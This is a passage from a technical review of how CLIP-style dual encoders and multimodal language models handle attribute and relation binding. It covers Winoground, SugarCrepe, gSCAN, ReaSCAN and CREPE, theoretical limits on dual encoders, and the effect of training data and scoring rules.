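In the 88 items that mean-erasure recovers, CLIP already scored the right caption higher for each picture, and only the comparison between pictures was wrong. In the next 134, CLIP scores the same caption higher for both pictures, so it is wrong for one of them. Joint matching corrects this error because the margin is larger for the picture that the caption describes. In the last 142, the wrong pairing has the higher total score.

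If CLIP's scores were random, about as many items would favour the right pairing as the wrong one. Instead, 258 favour the right pairing and 142 the wrong one, an excess of 116 items, or 29% of the test. The 26 short items can't account for this, because even if CLIP passed all of them, at least 62% of the rest would still favour the right pairing. CLIP's scores contain some information about how the words are arranged, but it is usually too weak to outweigh CLIP's general tendency to score one of the captions or pictures higher.

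Mean-erasure leaves 276 items in which at least one picture is matched to the wrong caption, and no rule that preserves CLIP's caption choices can fix them. Anudeep and Poddar doubt that better choices can be recovered from the summary vectors, because a small neural network trained on them scored only 50% to 51.5% on SugarCrepe's swaps. But that network also scored only 58.2% on replaced objects, where CLIP's own cosine picks the right caption about 90% of the time, so its failure on swaps is weak evidence that the vectors lack the necessary information.

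They also tested LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal language model that takes its image features from the patch vectors of a larger CLIP model. Its text score on Winoground was 46.75%, compared with 28.25% for the same CLIP model using its summary vectors. At least some of the wrong caption choices can therefore be avoided without changing the image encoder. However, LLaVA also replaces CLIP's text encoder with a much larger language model, which may account for part of the gain.

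## Limits proved for models that compare one image vector with one text vector

A dual encoder might fail at binding because of its training, or because one vector per picture and one per caption could never be enough. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation. They set training aside, suppose that an encoder could assign any vector of length 1 to any picture or caption, and ask whether any assignment would work.

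### The argument that a perfect CLIP is impossible

Kang and colleagues list four groups of conditions that a perfect set of vectors would have to meet:

- **Content:** A picture of a car and a ball scores higher with "car" than with "cup". Two pictures of a car in different colours are more alike than a car and a ball.
- **Binding:** A red car is closer to the word "red" than a black car is. A red car with a black ball has a different vector from a black car with a red ball.
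- **Space:** Pictures of the same objects in different places or relations have different vectors, and pictures that share a place or relation are closer than those that don't.
- **Negation:** "Not a cat" matches a cat picture worse than any other caption does. "Not a cat" and "not a dog" are closer to each other than "cat" and "dog" are.

They conclude that vectors that meet the content conditions can't fully meet any of the other three groups. The proof for binding starts with a picture of two objects. Its vector should be as similar as possible to those two objects and as different as possible from all others, and the best choice is the sum of the two object vectors, rescaled to length 1. A red car should stay close to cars in general but lean towards the word "red", so they write

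red car = (1 − δ) × car + p × red,

where δ is small and p brings the length back to 1. To see the result, let "car", "ball", "red" and "black" each have a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6:

| Scene | Sum of the two object vectors |
|---|---|
| Red car, black ball | (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) + (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6) = (0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6) |
| Black car, red ball | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) + (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6) |

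The two scenes have the same vector, so no caption can tell them apart.

This assumes that "red" adds the same thing to every object, which Kang and colleagues call a strong assumption. The assumption fails if each vector has a fifth number, 0.1 for a red car or a black ball and −0.1 for a black car or a red ball. The sums then end in 0.2 and −0.2, and their cosine is 0.96. If the captions have the same vectors as their scenes, each picture scores 1 with its own caption and 0.96 with the swapped one. These vectors still meet the content conditions for this small set of objects and colours.

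Kang and colleagues added random noise to the object vectors and found that the cosine between the two scenes' vectors stayed close to 1. But their binding condition only requires the cosine to be below 1, and an encoder could learn to add something that isn't random. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors do contain an extra part that encodes binding.

The proof for space has a similar weakness. It involves three pictures, where the first shares a location with the second and a relation with the third. It uses the vectors that maximise similarity to true captions minus similarity to false ones. This makes the spatial parts of the second and third pictures exact opposites, so the first can't be close to both. But the conditions don't require this maximum. For example, spatial parts of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) would put the first picture close to both of the others.

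Kang and colleagues infer that any fix has to stop comparing one image vector with one text vector. Their method computes the cosine between every word vector and every image-patch vector from a frozen CLIP, then has a small neural network score the grid of cosines. For words such as "above", it replaces the word's row in the grid with a fixed random row, so that the network can recognise the relation. Training on about 20,000 examples raised accuracy from 30.5% to 63.7% on What's Up and from 20.2% to 39.9% on a binding test with coloured shapes. Chance is 25% on both tests. A version that used a language model to find the relation words scored 63.8% on SugarCrepe's object swaps, compared with 60.2% for CLIP.

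A control network trained on only the two final vectors scored 25.4% on What's Up, which they take as confirmation that the final vectors lack the information. But Koishigarina and colleagues recovered binding from CLIP's final vectors with their linear map, which would be impossible if both arrangements had the same vector.

### Vectors that satisfy the conditions

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) proves that there are image and text vectors that meet two conditions. Each picture must score higher with its own caption than with a caption for any other scene, by some fixed margin. Each picture must also score higher with the name of every object it contains than with the name of any absent object.

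The construction first spreads out the vectors for object names so that a flat boundary can separate any small group from the rest. Each scene then gets a vector of length 1 that scores higher with every object present than with any absent one. The picture and its caption share this vector, so their score is 1. Every other caption scores less, because two different vectors of length 1 always have a dot product below 1. With N numbers per vector, this works for scenes of up to N/2 objects, or 256 for a CLIP with 512-number vectors.

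The proof doesn't show that training could find these vectors or that the margin would be large enough to be useful. Lo also leaves out the requirement that differently coloured versions of an object stay close together, and suggests that adding it back might make suitable vectors impossible for some numbers of objects and colours.

A more practical construction gives each object and each colour a random vector of +1s and −1s. A red car is represented by multiplying the vectors for "red" and "car" entry by entry, and a scene by adding up the vectors for its coloured objects. With k objects, the right caption scores about 2/k higher than one that swaps the colours of two objects. In Lo's simulation with 4,096-number vectors, the gap for eight objects was 0.249, against a prediction of 0.25.

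The product of the vectors for "red" and "car" resembles neither word's vector, so the image vector no longer matches "car". Adding the plain "car" vector back restores the match but halves the margin between swapped captions to about 1/k. Recognising objects and binding colours to them therefore share the vector's limited capacity, but both are possible, and the dual encoders that Uselis and colleagues trained on artificial scenes could do both.

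Any proof that dual encoders can't bind must therefore add a condition about how they build their vectors, how they are trained, or what else the vectors have to do. Lo proves a limit under each kind of condition.

### Nested structure

Some descriptions have parts within parts, as in "the dog behind the man who is holding the cup". Lo studies a standard way of encoding such descriptions as trees with D levels, where each node combines b parts. To combine the parts, the method multiplies each part's vector by a vector of +1s and −1s that marks its position, adds the results and rescales the sum to length 1.

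Suppose b = 2 and we swap the two parts at the bottom of the tree. The old and new vectors for that pair have a cosine of 0, so the margin, defined as 1 minus the cosine, is 1. One level up, the changed pair is one of two parts and the other part is unchanged, so the cosine is 1/2 and the margin is 1/2. Every further level halves the margin again. The general formula is

margin = 2b^(−D).

| Levels (b = 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
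|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin after a swap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The cosine between two random vectors of 512 numbers is typically about ±0.044, and the margin must be distinguishable from this noise. Lo's cautious threshold is ten times the noise, or 0.44, which leaves only two usable levels. A threshold equal to the noise would leave five. Each additional level requires vectors with four times as many numbers.

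The formula is exact when unrelated vectors are at exact right angles. For vectors with finitely many entries, the proof also requires each combined vector's length to be spread fairly evenly over its entries at every level. Lo proves that this holds on average but only outlines why it should hold with high probability. In simulations with vectors of 65,536 entries, the margin multiplied by b^D stayed within 0.014 of the predicted 2, apart from one special case.

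That case arises when every level uses the same position markers. In a two-level tree, the second part of the first pair then gets the same product of markers as the first part of the second pair. Swapping these two parts barely changes the final vector, however long the vector is. Using different markers at each level fixes this.

It's unclear how much of this applies to CLIP. The limit covers only encoders that build caption vectors this way, and an encoder could in principle assign well-separated vectors to a finite number of nested captions. Lo has not yet measured how the margin changes with nesting in real text encoders.

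### How much the loss rewards binding

Lo's limit on training is a precise version of the shortcut hypothesis that Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew from retrieval with shuffled captions. In a simplified form of contrastive training, each picture comes with its true caption and one wrong caption. If the true caption scores m higher than the wrong one, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)).

Let π be the probability that the wrong caption is the true one with two elements swapped. Compare a model that binds with one that gives every arrangement of the same words the same score. When the wrong caption is a swap, the second model ties, and its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The first model's loss can't go below 0, so binding saves at most 0.69. When the wrong caption contains different words, both models can reject it from the words alone. On average, therefore,

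saving from binding ≤ (π + π′) × log 2 + remainder,

where π′ is the probability that a random caption happens to contain the same words in a different arrangement. If these two probabilities add up to 1 in 10,000, binding lowers the average loss by at most 0.00007 plus the remainder. The remainder is small only if captions with different words are much easier to reject than swapped ones.

Getting every arrangement backwards also raises the average loss very little. On each swap, the loss rises by log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^(−m)), which equals m. If m averages 2 and π is 1 in 10,000, the average loss rises by about 0.0002. Training of this kind would therefore do little to correct a model that prefers the wrong arrangement, as FLAVA does on most of ARO's relations.

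The bound doesn't show that training leads to a bag of words. With unlimited capacity, a model that binds still achieves the lowest possible loss, and Lo doesn't establish which solution training reaches. The proof also uses one wrong caption at a time, while CLIP compared each picture with 32,767 wrong captions during training.

More frequent swaps help, as NegCLIP showed, but only to a degree. Lo cites a companion study on COCO in which raising π from 0 to 1 increased accuracy on swapped captions from 62% to only 70%. Accuracy remains that low even with the incentive, so the lack of incentive can't be the whole problem.

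### Paraphrases and swaps

People also use text vectors to find captions with similar meanings, so similar captions should have similar vectors. This can conflict with binding. Take "a red car and a blue dog", its swap "a blue car and a red dog", and a neutral list such as "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". If both captions have a cosine of at least 1 − δ with the list, each is at most √(2δ) away from it, and so they are at most twice that distance apart. The image vector has length 1, so its scores for the two captions can't differ by more than the distance between them:

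difference in score ≤ distance between captions ≤ 2√(2δ).

With a cosine of 0.98, for example, δ is 0.02 and the captions can be at most 0.4 apart.

The limit applies only if the wrong caption must also stay close to the list. It doesn't prevent an encoder from placing "a blue dog and a red car" close to "a red car and a blue dog" and far from the wrong caption, "a red dog and a blue car".

Lo measured these distances in 18 text encoders, using 675 combinations of two objects and two colours. The ceiling in this table is the average of 2√(2δ) over those combinations.

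| | Distance between swapped captions | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 0.195 | 0.789 | 25% |
| CLIP, small | 0.237 | 0.936 | 25% |
| CLIP, large | 0.293 | 1.131 | 26% |
| DAC-LLM | 0.262 | 0.933 | 28% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.299 | 0.940 | 32% |
| NegCLIP | 0.320 | 0.916 | 35% |

All 18 models used between 25% and 35% of the available distance, so they could move swapped captions about three times as far apart without moving either caption further from the list. Lo concludes that the weak incentive and the way the encoders combine words into a vector currently limit these models, rather than the number of dimensions or the need to keep similar captions together.

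The percentages depend heavily on the choice of list. The average of the two captions' vectors is also neutral between them, and using it as the starting point would put every model at almost 100%. A list worded more like the captions would probably give figures somewhere in between. The conclusion about dimensions doesn't depend on this measurement, because it follows from the proof that suitable vectors exist. The case for incentive and encoding rests partly on ruling out other causes. NegCLIP gives it some direct support, because the distance between swapped captions increased by a third while the model's ceiling hardly changed. But NegCLIP also differed from the other retrained models in its training data and in how many of its weights were adjusted.

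Lo also compared these distances with 14 models' results on SugarCrepe. When the wrong caption swapped objects, the average distance between the right and wrong captions was 0.27 and accuracy was 65%. When it replaced an object, the average distance was 0.49 and accuracy was 93%. Across five types of wrong caption, the correlation between distance and accuracy was 0.99. But distance didn't explain which models did better on swaps (the correlation was −0.15). A large distance makes a correct choice possible, but the choice also depends on the direction of the image vector.

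### What the training captions describe

Swapped captions are not the only way to change the incentive. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, trained small CLIP models from scratch on artificial pictures of one or two handwritten digits. The digits varied in colour, size, thickness, rotation, swelling and breaks in the line. The researchers controlled four properties of the data:

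- how often a picture contained two digits
- how often the caption mentioned both
- how many attributes it gave for each digit
- how often one digit stood out, which meant that it was in the centre and the caption always named it first.

They labelled 100 image-caption pairs from the web by hand to choose realistic values. About 95% of the pictures showed several objects, and the captions mentioned about 60% of them, with an average of 0.57 attributes per object. Some object stood out in about 90% of the pictures. The best values in their experiments were two digits in every picture and every caption, about 3.5 attributes for each digit, and no digit that stood out.

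The binding test swaps one attribute between the two digits, so chance accuracy is 50%. It counts only items where the model recognises that attribute on both digits.

| Training data | Colour | Average of six attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 50.5 | 51.9 |
| Realistic, larger vectors and batches | 54.7 | 59.0 |
| Realistic, plus swapped captions as in NegCLIP | 77.1 | 66.9 |
| Ideal | 94.7 | 82.8 |
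| Ideal, but one digit often stands out | 55.7 | 57.4 |
| Ideal, but few attributes per digit | 51.4 | 55.2 |
| Ideal, but 5% of pictures have one digit | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| Ideal, but 40% of captions omit a digit | 95.9 | 83.9 |
| Ideal, larger vectors and batches | 100.0 | 99.1 |

Better data helped much more than larger vectors and batches, and more than swapped captions. Two properties of the data accounted for most of the harm. When one digit usually stands out, the model can match pictures to captions by representing that digit and mostly ignoring the other. When captions rarely mention attributes, few of them require binding. Captions with too many attributes also hurt, probably because a long list of words identifies the picture without any binding.

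The models learned to bind attributes to digits even though the ideal data contained no deliberate swaps. Accidental swaps must have been rare, since two random captions name the same pair of digits only about once in fifty. Lo's bound allows for this result only through its remainder, which can be large when captions with different words are hard to reject. With ten digits and 19 attribute values, many captions share most of their words, and binding may also help the models tell those captions apart.

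The same trends appeared for combinations of digit and attribute that were absent from training, such as a green 0. Gurung and colleagues tested only artificial digits and estimated the realistic values from 100 examples, so it is unknown whether the trends hold for photographs. They suggest rewriting web captions so that some leave out the most prominent object. None of the captions they tested describes an action, so a model trained on such rewritten captions might learn which digit is red but not who is chasing whom.

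Familiar pairings can also make a model look better at binding than it is. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* reports that the true captions in ARO's attribute test overlap with pairings in COCO 79.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the swapped captions. A model trained on COCO could therefore do well by scoring familiar pairings higher. On artificial scenes, the accuracy of nine versions of CLIP fell steadily as more of the pairings were new.

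## gSCAN and coloured shapes: combinations absent from training

A model may bind "red" to "cube" because it has learned that particular pair rather than a rule for attaching colours to shapes. To find out which, researchers keep some combinations out of training and then test the model on them. This is hard with CLIP because it would mean filtering 400 million web captions and retraining the model. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues controlled every training example in gSCAN, the small artificial world they built for *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020).

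### Commands in a grid world

Each gSCAN example consists of a command, a 6 × 6 grid and the actions that carry out the command. The grid contains an agent and several circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. The model receives a list of each cell's properties, so it doesn't need to recognise objects from an image. It can walk, push, pull, stay, turn left or turn right, and it passes only if the whole sequence of actions is correct.

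In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) give the example "walk to a blue square". The agent faces east, and the square is one cell west and one cell south of it. The correct sequence is turn left, turn left, walk, turn left, walk. The first two turns point the agent west, and the third points it south. Adverbs make the sequence longer. "While spinning", for instance, requires four left turns before each step.

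All the tests use the main training set of 367,933 examples except the length test, which uses a larger grid. The table shows the percentage of correct sequences for the original recurrent network and for a transformer that Qiu and colleagues trained a year later.

| Test | What training leaves out | Original model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing in particular | 97.7 | 99.95 |
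| Yellow squares | The phrase "yellow square" | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| Red squares | Red squares as the target | 23.5 | 99.3 |
| Direction | Targets to the south-west | 0 | 0 |
| Relative size | "Small" for a circle of size 2 | 35.0 | 99.0 |
| Heavy objects | Pushing a square of size 3 | 92.5 | 99.98 |
| New adverb | All but one example of "cautiously" | 0 | 0 |
| Adverb and verb | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.7 | 22.2 |
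| Length | Sequences of more than 15 actions | 2.1 | – |

The original model did well only on the random test and on heavy objects, which need two pushes to move one cell. It had pulled the heavy square in training, and in the test it correctly pushed it twice. Its 35% on relative size overstates its ability, because when the command also named the circle's colour, it succeeded 53% of the time, about the rate expected from choosing at random between the two circles of that colour. On yellow squares, its results varied so much between training runs (a standard deviation of 39 points) that the average is weak evidence about the design.

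### Which tests later models solved

The transformer uses cross-modal attention, which passes information between the words and the grid cells in both directions before the model chooses any action. When Qiu and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell to 31% on yellow squares, 32% on red squares and 43% on relative size, but stayed at 97% on the random test. Cross-modal attention therefore mattered much more for new combinations than for familiar ones.

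It didn't help with directions or adverbs. On the direction test, the agent stopped in the right row or the right column 78% of the time but never in both. For the blue square in the example, the model predicted "turn right, walk", which takes the agent south until it is level with the square but never turns it west. On the two adverb tests, the agent stopped in the right place 98% and 88% of the time but got there in the wrong manner. The model therefore failed mostly at producing unfamiliar sequences of actions, not at matching words to a scene.

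Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023), in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, tried to solve this problem with worked examples. Given "pull while spinning", their system makes up similar commands for the same grid, predicts the actions for each, and gives a second model these examples along with the original command. They report a substantial improvement on one previously unsolved test and note that no earlier general method worked well on tests of this kind.

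### Commands that require word order

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) point out in *ReaSCAN* that a model can in principle follow gSCAN's commands without using word order. Each command has one verb, one description of an object and at most one adverb, so "walk to the red square cautiously" has only one meaning even with its words scrambled. The colour tests are also easier than they seem, because only about 63% of their items require both the colour and the shape to identify the target. That could inflate a weak model's score, but it can't explain the transformer's 99%.

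ReaSCAN adds relative clauses. One command is to pull a blue circle that shares a row with a small green square. The grids include objects that would become the target if two of the described objects exchanged attributes, so a model that represents which words are present but not how they group can't identify the right object. In the next table, the graph network is the better of the two models that Wu and colleagues tested. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal, 2022) introduced GroCoT, a modified version of Qiu's transformer.

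| What training leaves out | Graph network | Qiu's transformer | GroCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "yellow square" | 92.3 | 96.7 | 99.6 |
| Red squares as the target | 42.1 | 58.9 | 93.1 |
| The phrase "small cylinder" | 87.5 | 93.3 | 98.9 |
| Certain pairs of objects | 69.7 | 79.8 | 93.9 |
| A certain pair of relations | 52.8 | 59.3 | 86.0 |
| A third relative clause | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
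| A relative clause inside another | 22.1 | 25.5 | 27.3 |

One of Sikarwar and colleagues' changes corrected a binding error in ReaSCAN's input encoding. When an object lay in the corner of a box, the encoding added their properties together. A red circle in a blue box had the same code as a blue circle in a red box of the same size, so no model could distinguish them. Giving boxes their own entries raised accuracy on the new pair of relations, which includes "inside of", from 73% to 86%.

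The last row of the table is an unfair test. All training commands with two relative clauses join them with "and", as in "the square that is in the same row as the circle and in the same column as the cylinder". The test replaces "and" with "that is", so the second clause describes the circle instead of the square. Nothing in training shows this difference between the two connectors, and the replacement left about 94% of GroCoT's predictions unchanged. After Sikarwar and colleagues changed the training data to make the difference learnable, transformers handled the deeper clauses.

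They also found that GroCoT got 99.9% on every test if the command included the target's location. This suggests that ReaSCAN is hard because the model has to work out which object the command describes, whereas gSCAN's direction and adverb tests are hard because it has to produce the right actions. Qiu and colleagues had written other commands to test spatial relations, such as those about "a blue square north of a red circle". GroCoT averaged 98.8% on the held-out combinations in these commands, compared with 63.5% for Qiu's own model.

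A small transformer can therefore use the structure of a command and extend it to new combinations. But these models receive each object as a separate list of properties, and they train on several hundred thousand commands with a vocabulary of at most 35 words.

### Coloured shapes in rendered pictures

CLIP has to start from pixels and fit the whole scene into one vector. Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, tested a large version of CLIP on computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. It chose among five captions, so guessing would give 20%. There were three tests:

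- **One object:** The picture shows a red cube, and the wrong captions name other pairs of colour and shape.
- **Two objects:** The picture shows a red cube and a yellow sphere. The right caption is "red cube", and the wrong ones include "red sphere" and "yellow cube".
- **Relations:** The right caption is, for example, "cube behind cylinder". One wrong caption exchanges the shapes, one uses the opposite relation, and two name a shape that isn't there.

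Of the 24 colour-shape pairs, 14 were available for training, two were used to choose the best version of each model, and eight were used for the final test. The relational test held out pictures of a cylinder in front of a cube.

Lewis and colleagues also replaced CLIP's text encoder with compositional models, which combine word vectors by a fixed rule. They trained the word vectors to match CLIP's frozen image vectors. The simplest model adds the word vectors. The type-logical model turns an adjective into a matrix that acts on the noun's vector. The role-filler model combines each word's vector with a vector for its role, such as adjective or noun, and adds the results. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy on the training combinations, then on the held-out ones.

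| | One object | Two objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 94.2 / 92.4 | 27.0 / 31.4 | 26.8 / 0.0 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 99.0 / 78.5 | 86.9 / 0.3 | 49.6 / 0.0 |
| Addition | 99.8 / 85.2 | 32.5 / 21.4 | 25.4 / 25.5 |
| Type-logical | 100.0 / 0.9 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 67.2 / 0.0 |
| Role-filler | 98.9 / 80.6 | 25.2 / 20.4 | 25.2 / 22.8 |

The first row involves no training on these pictures, so CLIP's two figures only compare different sets of shapes. CLIP recognises single objects well, but with two objects its accuracy is 27% to 31%, which Lewis and colleagues describe as close to chance. It is more useful to compare this with the accuracy of a "bag of concepts" model, which detects red, yellow, a cube and a sphere, but not which colour belongs to which shape. Such a model can't choose between "red cube", "red sphere" and "yellow cube". If it can reject the other two captions, it will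 be right a third of the time, which is close to CLIP's accuracy.

Fine-tuning made CLIP worse on new pairs, partly because it biased the model towards familiar captions. In training, "green sphere" was sometimes the right answer, but "green cube" never was. When Lewis and colleagues trained only the vectors for the colour and shape words, accuracy on new single objects was 88.7%. Subtracting a constant from the scores of familiar pairs raised it to 96.3%, higher than CLIP's accuracy before fine-tuning. The same correction didn't help with two objects. The fine-tuned model's 0.3% accuracy is so far below chance that the model must tend to score wrong captions higher than right ones, so this accuracy is a poor measure of how much binding information the model has.

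The explicitly compositional models did no better. The type-logical model fitted the two-object training pictures almost perfectly but failed on nearly every new pair. Building syntax into the text side is therefore not enough, at least with 14 pairs to learn from. Lewis and colleagues attribute this failure to the way CLIP represents images. However, Koishigarina and colleagues could read colours from CLIP's image vectors when the pairs were familiar, so the problem seems to be, more specifically, in matching images to text for new pairs.

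The relational score of zero is less informative than it looks. The held-out pictures all show the same arrangement, which has two equivalent captions, "cylinder in front of cube" and "cube behind cylinder". CLIP's errors split exactly in half between captions that exchanged the shapes and captions that gave the opposite relation. Always choosing one caption, such as "cube in front of cylinder", would produce that split. A different fixed preference could have produced a much higher score. A small version of BLIP, for example, scored 50% on the arrangement used to choose models and 0% on the final one.

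### CREPE: unseen pairs and longer captions

In *CREPE*, Ma, Hong and colleagues (2022) looked for new combinations in natural images. They used dual encoders whose training captions are public and parsed those captions to list every object, attribute and relation, every pair such as "black dog", and every triple such as "man hugs child". They then sorted Visual Genome captions into three groups: those whose combinations all occur in the training data, those with familiar words but at least one new combination, and those with at least one new word.

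The model had to rank the true caption above several wrong ones, which people did without error. When the wrong captions differed from the true one by one word, new combinations lowered the success rate by 3 to 5 points for models trained on 12 or 15 million captions. For models trained on the 400 million captions of LAION-400M, the drop was more than 10 points and reached 12.5. This doesn't mean that more data made generalisation worse, because the LAION models did much better overall, and the other models may have dropped less because their scores were already lower.

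The drop is also hard to attribute to a failure of composition, since a bag-of-words model can handle new combinations of familiar words. A combination that never occurs in 400 million captions probably involves rare words or an unusual scene, either of which would make the item harder for other reasons.

CREPE's other test uses captions of four to twelve elements (objects, attributes and relations). Ma and colleagues took connected parts of Visual Genome's annotations and had GPT-3 turn the larger ones into sentences. As the captions grew longer, accuracy fell almost to chance when the wrong captions had one element replaced, and below chance when they had two swapped. Neither model size nor the amount of training data had a clear effect. Accuracy at naming ImageNet objects predicted a model's results on replacements fairly well, but explained only 7% of the variation on swaps in four-element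 captions and 8% in eight-element captions.

The swap results need particular caution because annotators judged only about 70% of the swapped captions to be valid wrong answers, and many of the rest may still fit the picture. Each item has five swapped captions, so if the faults were independent, only 0.7⁵, or 17%, of items would have all five valid. The faults probably cluster, so the real share should be higher, but even a perfect model would lose many points. Many of the captions are also implausible enough for a model to reject without the image, though that would raise scores.

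### More pictures or more combinations

CREPE compared already trained models, which differ in many ways besides their data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the data directly in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained image classifiers from scratch, without captions, to name two properties of a single pictured object, such as its colour and shape. If each property has n values, there are n² combinations. They trained the classifiers on k combinations for each value and tested them on the rest.

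When each property had three values and each value appeared in two combinations during training, the classifiers were almost perfect on familiar combinations. Their accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78 points when the digits appeared in colours they had not been paired with in training. Adding more pictures of the same combinations hardly helped. When each value appeared in only one combination, accuracy was still 60 to 80 points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones, even with four times as many pictures.

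That last experiment is an extreme case. If every red object in training is a cube and every cube is red, the pictures can't show whether "red" refers to the colour or the shape, however many red cubes are added. The result shows that more examples of the same combinations can't replace varied ones, but more data may still help once the combinations vary.

Uselis and colleagues found that more varied training data greatly improved accuracy on new combinations. Accuracy rose when they increased the number of values while keeping the number of pictures fixed, and also when they increased the number of combinations while keeping the values fixed. When training covered 25% to 75% of the combinations, accuracy on the rest was usually 60% to 80%. Above 75% coverage, it passed 90% on most of their datasets. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team used the test results to pick the best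 version of each model.

The classifiers that generalised best had nearly additive vectors, in which a red cube is close to the sum of one vector for "red" and another for "cube". Uselis and colleagues prove that, if the sums are exact and the property vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough. Suppose training includes red cubes, blue cubes and blue spheres. The vector for a red sphere follows from the other three:

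red cube − blue cube + blue sphere = (red + cube) − (blue + cube) + (blue + sphere) = red + sphere.

With one combination per value, there is no such chain from one pair to another.

They then tested frozen encoders by estimating the property vectors from two combinations per value. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape. At least one encoder passed 90% on some property in every dataset, but no encoder did so on all properties. Classifiers trained on the frozen features also kept improving with more combinations, so variety was still needed after large-scale training. Web data may not supply enough variety, since most adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M, including plausible ones such as "tiny seat".

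Adding vectors for colour and shape works well for recognising a new kind of object, but it doesn't capture which object has which colour, because swapping the colours of two objects leaves the sum for the scene unchanged. Training on more varied pictures of single objects could therefore improve recognition without helping a model match colours to objects. CLIP's results on the rendered shapes fit this, as it scored 92% on single objects and about a third on pairs.

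To handle scenes with several objects, models need training data in which it matters which features belong to which object. This data can be descriptions with swapped features, as in the 2026 experiment by Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, or captions that give several attributes for each object, as in the experiment by Gurung and colleagues.

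## Multimodal language models: tests of behaviour and of internal mechanism

CLIP compares one vector per picture with one per caption, but a multimodal language model receives a vector for each small patch of the picture. Another network converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors and the caption or question as one sequence, usually with the image vectors first. In each layer, attention lets every word use information from what came before it. When the model processes "eating" in "the horse is eating the grass", it can combine information from the patches around the horse's mouth with the fact that "horse" came before the verb.

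Such a model should lose less information about the picture, because Huang and colleagues found much more binding information in the region vectors than in the single summary vector. It should also lose less information about the caption, because the caption goes to a network trained to predict text, and word order matters for that task. Gandhi and colleagues did find smaller and steadier integration gaps in these models than in most contrastive ones.

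### Scoring by "yes" or by direct choice

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced VQAScore, which turns each caption into a question: "Does this figure show '[caption]'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes".

Small choices in how the score is calculated can change which caption wins. Suppose a model gives one caption a probability of 0.60 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no", with the rest going to other words, and gives a second caption 0.55 and 0.05. VQAScore uses the probability of "yes" alone, so the first caption wins. When scoring LLaVA, Bhattacharya divides that probability by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so the second caption wins, 0.92 to 0.67.

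The alternative is direct choice. In *Prompting Large Vision-Language Models for Compositional Reasoning* (2024), the model picks one of two captions for an image, or one of two images for a caption, and a program extracts the choice from its reply. This lowers the chance level of the group score from 16.7% to 6.25% (1/16), because a random guesser must get four separate answers right. With direct choice, a model can also favour whichever option comes first, as Kim and colleagues found with LLaVA-1.6 on SugarCrepe.

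The scoring rule can matter as much as the model. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, applied several rules to the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, with these results on Winoground:

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question about the whole caption (VQAScore) | 83.2 | 82.8 | 75.5 |
| Several questions, average probability of "yes" | 75.8 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| Several questions, plain yes or no answers (DSG) | 52.0 | 46.5 | 44.5 |

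DSG breaks a caption into small facts and asks about each one. For both "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug", it would ask whether there is a mug and whether there is grass, so those questions don't distinguish the captions. Plain answers also produce ties, which count as failures. When Ramos and colleagues replaced probabilities with plain answers but kept the same questions, the group score fell from 64.8% to 48.5%.

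Scoring rules that treat "yes" as the right answer to every question do even worse on negation. A caption such as "a dog but no cat" may lead to the question "Is there a cat?", where the right answer is "no". On a test with four captions per image, many of them negated, averaging the probability of "yes" gave 19.1% accuracy, below the 25% expected by chance. Ramos and colleagues instead had the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the caption alone, and scored how well the two answers agreed, which raised accuracy to 88.3%. VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole caption, had reached 84.7%, so the model could already handle most of these negations.

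### Winoground scores from GPT-4V to Qwen3.5

*The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task* (2023) tested GPT-4V by direct choice. The model's group score was 39.25% when it answered immediately and 58.75% when it was prompted to write a description first. Most of the gain came from the image score, which requires comparing two pictures.

The table also gives later results. The two for Molmo-7B, an open model, come from earlier work that Bhattacharya collected. The one for GPT-4.1 is the ordinary group score that Zhu and colleagues measured before switching to the easier joint matching.

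| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, answering at once (2023) | 69.25 | 46.25 | 39.25 |
| GPT-4V, describing first (2023) | 75.25 | 68.75 | 58.75 |
| Molmo-7B | 62.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 |
| Molmo-7B, trained on hard negatives (2025) | 66.8 | 66.3 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | – | – | 69.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (2026) | 74.5 | 72.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (October 2026) | 83.2 | 82.8 | 75.5 |
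| Humans (2022) | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

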